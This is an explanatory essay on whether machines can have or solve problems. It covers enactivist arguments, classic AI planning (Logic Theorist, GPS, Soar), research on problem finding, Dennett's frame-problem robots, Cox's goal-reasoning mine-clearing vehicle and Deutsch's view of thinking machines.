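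Commenting on *Computers plainly can't think*, an excerpt from the essay posted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Siddharth Muthukrishnan reconstructed the argument differently. On his reading, Noë holds that an activity counts as thinking only if it is tied to reflection on whether and how to do it, and that computers lack such reflection. Muthukrishnan objected that this excludes too much. Someone absorbed in a mathematical problem isn't asking whether the problem is worthwhile, and a driver is rarely asking whether the traffic rules make sense, but both are thinking. If it is enough that they could reflect, he added, then language models qualify too. His example was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent model, which he said would notice that a mathematical question was badly worded and ask for clarification.

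Another commenter defended Noë by appealing to struggle instead of reflection, and said that tasks are not difficult for machines in the way they are for people. An opponent answered that a program writing its own piano lessons might rate Bach as hard and Busoni as harder. The defender replied that people struggle with a task because they want to succeed at it, and that a machine can no more want to win at chess than it can want to eat. On this view, a machine could want to eat only if it took in food for nourishment and this need shaped its way of life. The opponent conceded that nobody had explained what it would be for a machine to desire something, but thought this left open whether a machine could play the piano.

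The defence from desire applies to problems better than the argument from reflection does. A third commenter asked about shellfish, which presumably don't reflect on what they are doing. A mussel drying out on a rock has a problem if that requires only the irritability Jonas attributed to living things, but not if it requires entanglement in Noë's full sense. Noë's essay uses both ideas, but only irritability supports the claim that needs are what matter.

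In his essay on the pocket calculator, Hauser noted an irony in this line of argument. Philosophers used to argue that animals had no minds because they could not calculate. Now that machines can calculate, philosophers argue that machines have no minds because they lack the emotion and perception that people share with animals. This change in standards is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the new standard is wrong.

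### Problems with nothing vital at stake

People who fail to solve a chess problem in the newspaper are no hungrier and in no more danger than before. If only a threat to survival could make something a problem, chess problems would not be problems, yet they are among the clearest examples.

Dewey's answer was that a disciplined mind delights in what is doubtful, and that nobody loves thinking without an interest in problems as such. Creating new problems is even an aim of science. In his account, this intellectual curiosity develops out of the restless curiosity of organisms. The chess player's interest therefore has a biological history even though her survival isn't at stake, and Noë could add that she will be annoyed if she fails.

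Both answers replace needs with interests, and enactive theorists have tried to explain where such interests come from. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits can form autonomous identities beyond that of the organism. A habit of playing chess, for example, partly sustains itself, because playing strengthens the habit and the habit leads to more playing. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama find norms in how patterns of perceiving and acting depend on one another and on goals, so that failure is a breakdown in their coordination. In their main example, infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place watch someone hide it in another, but still reach for the first. The infants fail by the standard of their own goal, though nothing vital is at stake.

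These proposals deal with chess, but they also make it harder to exclude machines. If a self-sustaining pattern of activity can give rise to norms, a robot whose skills support one another might have norms without a metabolism. Enactivists can reply that habits count only in something already alive, but they would then have to explain what life adds to a habit of playing chess, since losing the game threatens nobody's life.

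People also solve other people's problems. A plumber may mend a pipe in a stranger's flat even though the leak threatens nothing of his. A defender of the view might say that he makes the problem his own because he wants to be paid or takes pride in his work. But suppose he is paid whatever happens and doesn't care about the job. If he finds the leak and mends it, the tenant would still be right to say that he solved her problem.

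The four-step argument shows at most that a computer has no problems of its own. Concluding that it solves none requires the further premise that only someone who has a problem can solve it, and the indifferent plumber is a counterexample. A defender could reply that even the plumber knows what it is like to be flooded, while a robot doesn't. But that would make knowledge of needs the test, and it is not clear that a being must have needs itself to get that knowledge.

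### Machines that could fare badly

Another response is to accept the connection between needs and problems and try to build machines that have needs. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, chemistry and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. Man and Damasio asked what would allow a machine to care about what it does. They suggested robots made of soft, vulnerable materials fitted with sensors. These robots would have to regulate their own condition and could evaluate their behaviour by its effects on that condition. Man and Damasio thought such a machine might have an equivalent of feelings. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) also treats self-concern as a biologically inspired direction for robotics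 research.

Ordinary delivery robots already monitor something that resembles a need, their battery charge. When the battery runs low, the robot breaks off its trip and drives to a charger. If it doesn't get there, it stops, much as an animal that finds no food eventually does. Jonas's comparison with the engine suggests a difference. Somebody can recharge a robot a month after its battery runs flat, but nobody can revive a starved animal. Running out of power seems bad for the delivery and the robot's owner, but it doesn't damage the robot.

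Designers could remove this difference by storing the robot's program and everything it had learned in memory that is erased when the power fails, so that a flat battery would end the robot for good. Few people would conclude that this made charging good for the robot. Permanent loss is not enough to create a need, since a candle that burns down is also gone for good and needs nothing. Enactivists would add that this robot still doesn't produce or repair itself. Its designers chose the battery level at which it turns back, and it would have turned back at any other level they set.

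The simulated robots that Di Paolo discusses come somewhat closer to having needs. They steered towards lights, and the connections between their simulated neurons changed whenever the neurons' activity left a certain range. When Di Paolo swapped their left and right light sensors, the robots at first drove away from the lights, but many eventually recovered. Nothing in their history had prepared them for the swap, but it upset an internal balance that they were built to restore, and so they adapted. A robot that failed to recover would have lost only its ability to find the light, so it had something that works like a need without the stakes that Jonas thought essential.

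Opinions differ on whether engineers can go further. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that autonomy and adaptivity could be modelled formally with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which organisms persist by keeping their sensory states within expected bounds. The paper suggests that such models could help engineers think about building both properties into machines, but acknowledges that critics deny that the principle can model them at all. Froese and Ziemke call enactive AI a significant challenge to existing methods, but they don't call it impossible. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, which defends Noë, however, describes the gap between human consciousness and machines as "ontological" rather than merely technological. That claim needs its own argument, because if needs come from how a system is organised, as enactivists believe, it is unclear why only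 evolved things could be organised that way.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a related view of consciousness in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (Noema, 2026). He doubts that AI could be conscious and thinks consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. He warns that people who confuse themselves with their machines overestimate the machines and underestimate themselves, which is close to Noë's complaint about Turing. But Seth's position doesn't settle whether machines encounter problems. Someone could accept it and still say that a plant short of water has a problem, although the plant feels nothing. Others will find it odd to say that anything matters to a plant, and for them the argument about needs is an argument about feeling.

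### The verdict on the three cases

On the open route, a patient needs medicine. Without a robot to send, the pharmacist would have had the problem of getting it across the river. The robot computes a route, but it needs nothing and would be no worse off if no route existed.

On this view, the closed bridge is likewise no problem for the robot, even though its plan fails and its program records the cause. A human courier at the same barrier might be cold, late for dinner or worried about the patient, and any of these would make the closure a problem for him. Nothing like this is true of the robot. If it gets the medicine across by ferry, a defender of the view can still allow that it solved the patient's problem, as the indifferent plumber solved the tenant's. The hardest case for the view is a robot with a low battery whose only charger is at the clinic. The closure then threatens the robot's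 own continued operation, and whether that gives it a problem depends on whether a low battery counts as a need.

The leaking pipe is a problem for the residents even if they are asleep and nobody has noticed the gas, because their lives are in danger. Having needs would not be enough to make the residents' problem the robot's own. A robot of the kind that Man and Damasio propose might detect the gas, register an explosion as a threat to its own body and drive away. It would have encountered and solved a problem of its own, but the sleeping residents would still be in danger. To treat the leak as a problem for them, the robot would have to be concerned about what happens to other people, and a need to preserve itself doesn't give it that concern.

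## The view that a problem is a gap between a goal and known means

People who hold the information-processing view think that a system has a problem whenever it has a goal and no stored way of reaching it, and that it solves the problem by finding a way. On this view, the delivery robot can have a problem without caring about the patient, because the destination in its memory is enough to give it a goal.

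Newell and Simon developed this view in the 1950s with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the American research institute RAND. In their programs, a description of the desired situation replaces the want in their verbal definition, and the absence of a stored procedure replaces the lack of knowledge.

### The formal definition

Researchers in automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions, define a problem as a triple (Σ, s₀, g). Here s₀ is the starting state, and g is the goal, a condition that some states satisfy and others don't. Σ describes what can happen, and it has three parts of its own, Σ = (S, A, γ):

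- S is the set of possible states.
- A is the set of actions.
- γ is the successor function. If action a is possible in state s, then γ(s, a) is the state that results.

A solution is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads from s₀ to a state sₙ that satisfies g. The first action produces the state s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), the second produces s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on until sₙ.

The manual for Soar, a problem-solving system from the early 1980s, uses a puzzle with three blocks on a table. The goal is to stack them in a particular order, say red on white on blue. S contains 13 arrangements if a block's position on the table doesn't matter. Each action moves one uncovered block onto the table or onto another uncovered block. Six actions are possible at the start, because each of the three blocks can go on either of the other two. Moving white onto blue and then red onto white is a solution.

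The triple describes the puzzle equally well whether a program has the two moves stored or has to find them. Anyone who thinks of a problem as a gap must therefore add that the solver doesn't yet have a solution. The triple also omits any reason for wanting to leave the starting state, an omission that *The Problem with Problems* criticises.

### Search and the Logic Theorist

A program can solve the block puzzle by trying every sequence of moves, but most problems have far too many sequences to try. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) describes the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

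The program saved this time by using heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising steps without guaranteeing success. For example, it worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. To find a stored theorem that it could turn into the new one by substituting terms, it tried only those that resembled the new theorem, about a tenth of the total. Ohlsson describes heuristic search as choosing an action tentatively, anticipating its outcome, evaluating that outcome, and backing up if it looks bad. A solver can do all this internally, so it can reject a move without making it.

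Newell and colleagues asked the program to prove the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic, and let it store each theorem it proved. It proved 38. It proved one of the later theorems in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but could not prove it when given only the axioms. When they added a single earlier theorem as a hint, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. These results are what one would expect if a problem is a gap between a goal and known means, since the goal stayed the same and only the known means changed.

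The Logic Theorist also produced problems that nobody had given it. In one case it was asked to prove "p implies p", where p stands for any statement. It had already stored the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so it only needed to prove "(p or p) implies p", which it found among its axioms. Earlier in the same search, it had generated the problem of proving p itself. This can't be done, because p can stand for a false statement, so an experimenter would have had no good reason to assign it.

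### Means-ends analysis

The Logic Theorist's methods worked only for logic. In 1957 the same three researchers began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which kept its methods separate from the description of the task so that one program could work on many kinds of problem. Its main method, means-ends analysis, came from studying people who thought aloud while working on logic problems. They often chose a step because it would reduce the difference between what they had and what they wanted.

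Two of Newell's former students, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, explain the method with a traveller who is at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The available actions include walking, driving, taking a cab, flying and buying a ticket. Worked by hand, the method goes like this:

1. Compare the current state with the goal. The traveller is more than 2,000 miles from the office.
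2. Choose the action that best reduces this difference, without yet asking whether it is possible. Flying is the best choice.
3. Try to apply the action. It fails, because a traveller can board a plane only at an airport and with a ticket, and this one is on a university campus without a ticket.
4. Treat the failure as a new problem, with the goal of being at the airport with a ticket.
5. Apply the same method to the new problem. Buying a ticket removes one difference and taking a cab removes the other.
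6. Return to the original action, which is now possible. After the flight, the remaining difference is a short drive.

The goal in step 4 is a subgoal, which a system adopts because reaching it will help with another goal. The user typed in only a starting point and a destination. The programmer typed in the fact that flying requires an airport and a ticket, but did not tell the program to go to an airport. If the destination had been across the street, the program would not have adopted that subgoal.

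Subgoals can also lead a program away from a solution. Newell and Simon noticed that the parts of GPS working on a subgoal had no information about the larger task, and could go further and further down an unproductive path. People were more flexible. They might plan the whole trip roughly before thinking about tickets, and they switched between the rough plan and the details as they went. A later version of GPS solved a simplified problem first and then filled in the details, but it never switched between the two as flexibly as people did.

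### Impasses in Soar

Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom later developed Soar, in which an observer can tell from the record of a run when the system encountered a problem. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that programmers supply with knowledge for particular tasks. Its basic unit of action is the operator, which may be internal, like adding two numbers, or external, like driving forward. Some rules propose operators, others evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the chosen one. A fixed procedure uses the proposals and evaluations to try to select a single operator. If the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse.

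Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, distinguishes three types:

- In a state no-change impasse, no rule proposes an operator. Laird describes a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward as long as nothing is in the way. When an object comes within range, the proposal disappears. If no other rule proposes anything, the robot has reached this kind of impasse.
- In an operator tie or conflict, rules propose several operators but don't determine which is best. A robot that wants to reach a distant room may have one operator for each adjacent room and no rule for choosing between them. In a conflict, the evaluations contradict one another, as when one rule ranks the left door above the right and another ranks the right above the left.
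- In an operator no-change impasse, Soar has selected an operator but lacks the knowledge to carry it out at once. A robot may select "fetch" when no rule says directly how to fetch something. It then has to break the task down into finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning.

The Soar manual lists ties and conflicts as separate types of impasse and adds another, constraint failure, which occurs, for example, when the rules both require and prohibit the same operator.

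Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve it. The substate describes what caused the impasse, and Soar can use all its usual methods there, including planning, searching its memory and asking someone for advice. The robot choosing between rooms, for example, can simulate entering each one and compare how close it would be to its destination. If Soar reaches another impasse in the substate, it creates a second substate below the first.

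When a substate produces a result, Soar works out which facts about the original situation the result depended on and stores them in a new rule, a process called chunking. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) illustrates this with a simulated baseball pitcher, Joe Rookie, who can't decide between a curve ball and a fast ball. In the substate, he recalls a windy game in which a left-handed batter hit a fast ball for a home run. It is windy again and the batter is left-handed, so he prefers the curve ball. He also acquires a rule to prefer it in such conditions, so the next time they arise there is no impasse, and the choice is an exercise rather than a problem, in the terms used for the Tower of Hanoi.

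However, an impasse is not quite the same as a problem. Laird notes that an operator no-change impasse can arise just because an action takes time. A robot halfway across a room may have nothing to do but wait, and few people would call that a problem. An impasse can also end without a solution. If a robot can't decide which of several blocks to use and a person takes away all but one, the impasse disappears. Conversely, a robot whose rules clearly select the wrong action may drive into a ditch without reaching an impasse. Soar's impasses mark gaps in the program's knowledge of what to do next, so they don't reveal problems that arise when that knowledge is wrong.

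The Logic Theorist and GPS are now historical systems, and most current AI agents use language models instead of an architecture like Soar. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) nevertheless traces a line of descent from such architectures to these agents. A language-model agent typically forms subgoals by writing a list of steps. It reads this list as part of its input while it works and can revise it when a step fails.

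### Why awareness and feeling seem to add nothing

Newell and colleagues claimed that their theory removed the mystery of problem solving by showing that "nothing more need be added" to make a successful problem solver. They argued that the Logic Theorist could only read, write, store, erase and compare patterns, but that this was enough to find proofs, which people must think to do. If these abilities are enough, an explanation of problem solving doesn't need to mention awareness.

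In a later article, *Human Problem Solving: The State of the Theory in 1970*, Simon and Newell compared explanations of thinking to explanations of a magic trick. Saying that the rabbit "materialized" in the hat explains nothing. They thought vague talk of mental powers explained no more, and warned readers not to imagine a little person inside the head who does the searching. Writing a theory as a program guards against such empty explanations, because a program that contains a magical instruction won't run.

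They thought the Logic Theorist suggested, but did not prove, that human thinking needs nothing more than these simple abilities. They also held that a program explains how people solve problems only to the extent that it finds its solutions in the same way. This partly answers Preston, who would say that the program yields the product of reasoning without the activity. Newell and Simon wanted to reproduce the activity too, and they compared the steps of their programs with what people said while thinking aloud. But Preston could reply that a match between the two sequences of steps doesn't show that the program's steps are steps of reasoning.

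The argument is also stronger against phenomenal consciousness than against functional awareness. A Soar substate contains information about what has gone wrong, and Soar uses it to decide what to do, so functional awareness is part of the explanation. Laird thinks Soar has too little functional awareness. He rates Soar "no" for self-awareness, because its agents have no explicit representation of themselves, and only "partial" for the ability to reason about their own reasoning.

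Laird leaves open whether artificial agents need real emotion, but he sees a possible use for it as a source of internal rewards that would work across many tasks. Someone who holds the information-processing view can accept this and treat the rewards as more processing. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) explicitly takes this approach, identifying surprise, nervousness and relief with patterns in how Soar meets and resolves an impasse. It proposes that Soar would need only a module that recognises these patterns to have the emotions. Many people will think this leaves out what relief feels like. A defender can agree but question whether the feeling would help explain how Soar found its next step.

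### The objection that the programmer did the hard part

The main objection is that people supplied both the goal and the space of possible actions, so the program only had to search where they told it to look. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among the weaknesses of GPS. A programmer had to decide that the travel problem involved locations, tickets and money, and leave out everything else. Laird and Rosenbloom consider this choice a key insight in solving any problem. Soar's manual likewise acknowledges that the architecture cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge to it.

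DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle that Newell and Simon often studied, shows how much difference this choice can make. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver starts out knowing that D is 5. The last column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R must be odd. A program that only assigns digits to letters and checks the sums has to discover this by trial and error. A program that also tracks carries and whether each number is odd or even can work it out in one step, because whoever decided to include odd and even numbers has already solved part of the puzzle.

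Defenders reply that people inherit goals and concepts too. Noë's critics can make the same point about goals. Newell and colleagues compared loading the Logic Theorist's program to training a person in symbolic logic. A student who proves a theorem has usually been given the axioms, the rules of inference and the exercise, but the student still solved it. Although the experimenters knew exactly what was in the program's memory, in practice they could predict in detail what it would do only by working through the program by hand.

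This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a problem belongs to whoever supplied the goal. It answers the point about formulation less convincingly, because people also go beyond what others have taught them. Ohlsson calls the theory of heuristic search "seriously incomplete" for this reason. Newell and Simon themselves suggested in the early 1970s that researchers should ask where problem spaces and search strategies come from.

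Later programs have closed some of this gap. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in ordinary language, including the goal, the legal moves and what counts as losing, so its programmers did not have to write a separate description of each game. But a teacher still had to explain the games, and Laird writes that Rosie can't get very far without a person to guide it closely. For example, it can't form new abstract concepts on its own. After working on Soar for 40 years, he thought it most lacked the ability to develop from innate knowledge into an agent capable across many tasks.

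The objection applies less clearly to language-model agents, because no programmer lists all the steps they may consider, though people wrote much of the text the models learned from. Laird's criticism concerns what existing programs can do, so someone who accepts it can still say that GPS solved the travel problem once the program had a description of it, just as a person can solve a puzzle that somebody else devised.

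### How the view applies to the robot

On the open route, the robot has a destination but no stored route to it, so it has a problem by the broad definition, and it solves the problem by computing a route. Whether it has a problem by Soar's stricter criterion is less certain, because there may be no impasse if one operator calls a route-finding routine that immediately returns a route. A robot that has to compare roads in a substate does reach an impasse, even if it ends up with the same route.

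The closed bridge is a clear case of a problem because the robot still has its goal, but the means it had planned to use no longer work. If the rule for driving forward stops applying at the barrier and no other rule supplies an action, the robot reaches an impasse. It might then consider the ferry, find that it can't board without a ticket, and adopt the subgoal of getting one. Nobody would have told it to buy a ticket, although somebody would have had to give it a way to learn that ferries cross rivers and require tickets. If it knows of no action that would get it across, it still has a problem but can't solve it.

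The leaking pipe is not a problem for the robot if its only goal is to deliver the medicine, because the leak doesn't stop it from reaching the clinic. If the robot also had the goal of keeping people safe, the leak could be a problem for it even if nobody had ever mentioned gas to it. But it would first have to work out that the gas endangers the people nearby. Until then, its rules may determine each step of the delivery, and it can drive past the pipe without reaching an impasse.

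## The view that recognising a problem is the missing step

Some people accept that chess programs and route planners solve problems, but think that machines still fall short at recognising them. In their view, a person has nearly always noticed the problem first and stated it in a form the program could use. Psychologists call recognising or formulating a problem "problem finding", to distinguish it from solving one that somebody has already stated. For example, a woman who smells gas on her way to the shops may stop, although the leak has nothing to do with her errand, while a delivery robot drives on because the leak doesn't affect its route.

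### Presented and discovered problems

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied problem finding in art students. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, 31 students came one at a time to a studio where a researcher watched them work. Each had an hour to draw a still life using any of 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. About half the students quickly chose some objects, arranged them and sketched an outline, then spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others picked objects up, turned them over, rearranged them, changed materials and started again. Some explored for as long as 50 minutes and had to rush the drawing.

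Art critics judged the explorers' drawings more original and more pleasing. Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about their exhibitions, dealers and sales. The explorers had been far more successful. Of the 11 students who had explored least, eight had given up art. *Problem finding in art*, an account from the Dutch arts university HKU, differs on some details. It reports that the researchers traced all 31 students and that about half had given up art.

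Getzels went on to distinguish presented problems from discovered ones. edCircuit's *Connecting Creativity and Problem Finding & Solving* illustrates a presented problem with a teacher who asks what three apples and two oranges cost, at 50 cents an apple and 30 cents an orange. The teacher supplies the problem, and a method for solving it exists even if the pupil doesn't know it. With a discovered problem, the solver has to work out what the problem is, as the art students did, since nobody told them what their drawings should try to achieve.

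Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, calls the findings decisive, but the study was small and could not show that exploring caused the later success. Students who were already more committed to art might have both explored more and persisted longer. Later research is mixed. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity*, describes a 1976 study that used a similar method and found that people who did more to formulate a problem did worse at solving it. He combined the results of 40 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Even this correlation may partly reflect overlapping definitions, since many researchers count the ability to find problems as part of creativity.

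Abdulla also searched four databases for publications from 1950 to 2015 and found 16,848 with "problem solving" in the title but only 125 with "problem finding". Psychologists have therefore studied problem finding, the step that machines are supposed to lack, much less than problem solving, which machines can already do.

The art students made their discovery during an assignment, since the researchers had told them to draw a still life. A student who put down her pencil because she smelled smoke would be a closer human parallel to the leaking pipe.

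### Dennett's robots

Recognising a problem requires picking out the few facts that matter from the many that don't. Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated how hard this is with a story about three imaginary robots. The first, R1, had only one task, to fend for itself. Its designers arranged for it to learn that its spare battery was in a locked room with a time bomb. Nobody ordered it to fetch the battery, but R1 found the room and the key, and planned to pull out the wagon holding the battery. It got the wagon out before the bomb exploded, but the bomb was on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

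The designers built a new robot, R1D1, that deduced the side effects of its plans. It had just proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, and had started working out how many times the wheels would turn, when the bomb went off. Their next model, R2D1, labelled implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it could ignore the irrelevant ones. It was still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb exploded.

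Dennett blamed all three failures on the frame problem. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced the term for a narrower difficulty about how planning programs represent the world, but Dennett used it more broadly. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the broad version as the difficulty of explaining how anything that isn't magical can respond to what is relevant in its context. R2D1 shows that a robot can't check each fact for relevance, because each check takes time and there are too many facts.

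People somehow avoid this. In Dennett's example, a man who makes himself a turkey sandwich at midnight relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and that beer he has poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. He doesn't stop to consider either fact, but he would change his plan at once if he learned that the turkey was poisoned. Dennett therefore considered the frame problem a puzzle about all intelligence that people discovered by working on AI.

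R1 recognised without being told that a bomb beside its battery was a reason to act. Dennett gave it that ability for the sake of the story. But R1 missed a problem that its own plan created. A delivery robot that detected the gas leak could fail in the same way if it warned the residents by ringing their electric doorbells, because a spark might set off the explosion it was trying to prevent.

When Dennett wrote, researchers expected that they would have to install this kind of everyday knowledge in a machine or find a way for the machine to learn it. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from text. But more knowledge alone would not have saved R1, because it already had the relevant fact and failed to use it when it mattered.

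### Cox's definition

Michael Cox, a computer scientist at Wright State University in Ohio, thinks that researchers have neglected problem recognition partly because of how they define a problem. In *The Problem with Problems* (2020), he makes three complaints about the standard formal definition in terms of states, actions and a goal:

1. It doesn't state what is wrong with the starting state.
2. It gives no reason why reaching the goal would solve a problem, so a system that reaches the goal can't explain why it was worth reaching.
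3. It requires a person to supply the problem, because a system can't infer one from the definition.

Cox illustrates the complaints with toy blocks. A person gives a planning program the goal of having block A on block B, and the program puts it there. If something changes, the program adapts its plan to restore the arrangement, but only because it was given that goal. Cox calls this a puzzle. He then imagines that the blocks form a house and that the program puts a triangular block on top to keep the rain out. The movements are much the same, but now there is a problem because water can get into somebody's living space.

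A program that had this reason could do things the first program couldn't. If the triangular block went missing, the program could look for something else that sheds water. If the owner decided to demolish the house, it could drop the goal. Cox's complaints are therefore about what a machine can do, and he doesn't claim that it must feel anything about the rain.

He proposes that a situation is a problem for an agent when there is a significant risk that it will limit the agent's choice of actions or goals, including goals the agent doesn't have yet. A homeowner who doesn't want to sell still has a problem if her neighbours abandon cars in the street and the value of her house falls, because she might want to sell later. An agent's actions can be limited too, as when workers can't operate their factory's new machinery and so can no longer do their job.

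The homeowner has no problem by the definition that Newell and Simon gave in words, since there is nothing she wants and can't get. Cox's definition covers threats like this one better, but it fits other cases badly. A toothache is a problem even for someone who can still do everything she had planned. Cox could reply that this person has the goal of being free from pain. But then the toothache is a problem because she isn't getting something she wants, and the reference to limited choice adds little. The definition also depends heavily on the word "significant", because almost anything people do closes off other options. A man who accepts one job may have to turn down another, which need not be a problem for him.

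Cox also offers a formal version. In its reduced form, a problem consists of four things, (s꜀, sₑ, Bₖ, H꜀):

- s꜀ is the state that the agent currently observes.
- sₑ is the state that it expected.
- Bₖ is its background knowledge, including the actions it can take and its methods for forming goals and plans.
- H꜀ is the history of its goals, plans and actions so far.

Cox defines a solution as an explanation of what has gone wrong, a new goal that the explanation justifies, and a plan for reaching that goal. In the standard definition, the goal is instead part of the problem.

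To solve problems in this form, an agent would have to recognise the problem, explain what caused it, and formulate a goal that would remove the cause or otherwise solve the problem, all without help. Cox considers these three tasks together the next grand challenge for AI.

### A vehicle that clears mines

Cox's proposal belongs to goal reasoning, the study of systems that form, change and drop their own goals while they act. The computer scientist Hector Muñoz-Avila describes the basic cycle of one approach, goal-driven autonomy, in *Training intelligent systems to think on their own* (Pfitzer, 2013). An agent expects something to happen, detects a discrepancy, tries to explain it, and forms a new goal. He argues that such agents are needed because programmers can't foresee everything that, for example, an automatic air-quality system will encounter.

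An agent may need to find problems even if it never departs from its mission. Rescuers who send a robot into a collapsed building to look for survivors don't know which staircases are unsafe or which doors are jammed, so the robot has to find out for itself.

Cox demonstrates his ideas with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. Ships cross the harbour along a single lane, and the program that controls the vehicle, MIDCA, has been built to keep track of its goals and expectations. The simulation goes as follows:

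1. MIDCA starts with three goals, which are to clear mines from two areas of the lane and to have the vehicle back in storage at the end. It makes a plan with seven steps.
2. On the way to the first area, the vehicle's sonar detects a mine outside the lane. MIDCA expected that stretch of water to be clear, so this is a discrepancy.
3. MIDCA explains the mine by supposing that an enemy vessel laid it. Because the mine is outside the lane, it doesn't endanger the ships. MIDCA adopts the goal of avoiding it, and adds two steps to the plan, one to go round the mine and another to continue to the first area.
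4. The vehicle clears the first area and sets off for the second. Between them, its sonar detects another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane.
5. MIDCA gives the same explanation, but this mine does endanger the ships. It adopts the goal of clearing the mine, adds steps for clearing it and travelling on, and carries out the revised plan.

While it carries out the revised plan, the program has five goals, only three of which people gave it. It inferred that the two mines were unexpected, that only one endangered shipping, and that it should therefore clear that one and avoid the other. It also worked out how to fit both new goals into a plan it had already begun.

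The designers supplied much of what made these inferences possible. They specified the boundaries of the lane, the fact that mines inside it endanger ships, and the methods for turning an explanation into a goal. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni, Cox and colleagues, describes a closely related version of the vehicle, whose explanations they engineered by hand. When that vehicle detects something unexpected, it looks for a matching explanation and treats the discrepancy as a problem only if it finds one. Otherwise it carries on with its plan. The mine outside the lane matches no stored explanation, so the vehicle doesn't even form a goal of avoiding it. A drifting log big enough to damage a ship would presumably match nothing either.

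Kondrakunta and colleagues had good reason to want an agent that doesn't respond to every discrepancy. In their example, a roommate's unexpected loud music is a problem for a student if she is preparing for an exam but not if she is doing her laundry. To measure the benefit, they compared an agent that ignored unexpected mines, one that cleared all of them, and one that cleared only those it classified as problems. Six ships then tried to cross the harbour. When the ships set out shortly after the vehicle and there were many mines, the selective agent got two more ships across than the agent that cleared everything, which had wasted time outside the lane. This shows that it is useful to distinguish problems from harmless surprises, although the designers had already told the agent how to do so.

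It is also unclear whose problem the second mine was. It limited the ships' choices, but the vehicle could have gone round it, as it had the first. Kondrakunta and colleagues define a discrepancy as a problem only if no plan can achieve one of the agent's goals until the discrepancy is gone. Taken literally, this doesn't seem to cover their example, because the vehicle could leave the mine where it was and still clear the second area. The mine meets the definition only if the vehicle already has the goal of keeping the ships safe. In practice, the designers built in that concern, and the vehicle acts on it.

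Cox writes that he does "not claim to have solved the task of independently recognizing a problem", and that separating true problems from minor discrepancies is difficult. He presents the simulated vehicle as a first step and problem recognition as a challenge for other researchers.

### Deutsch's stronger demand

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, would ask for much more than a vehicle that adds goals to its list. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) compared a chess program with a machine that could really think. Engineers have improved chess programs by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A thinking machine could also learn to win at chess, but it could refuse to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't consider any of these options, and Deutsch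 argued that this limitation makes it good at chess.

In his view, objectives are ideas like any others. A thinker creates them while searching for understanding, and keeps changing and improving them. He therefore held that a thinking program must choose its ideas by methods, criteria and objectives of its own. Such a program could be deterministic, he thought, as long as nobody could know in advance which ideas it could never consider. He concluded that engineers can't create a thinking program by defining an objective and training a program to meet it, although they make most useful programs that way.

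Deutsch also claimed that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes the person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If this were true of machines, a robot that could think only about deliveries would be worse at dealing with the closed bridge, not just the leaking pipe. But his evidence is about people. He argued that early human cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that people made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. A robot that has never had other interests has not had them suppressed, so we can't infer from his argument how well it would cope with the bridge.

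Deutsch has since accepted a hypothetical example of a machine that would meet his demand. In September 2025, at an event described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch replied that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He also said that human thinking is mainly about "choosing motivations".

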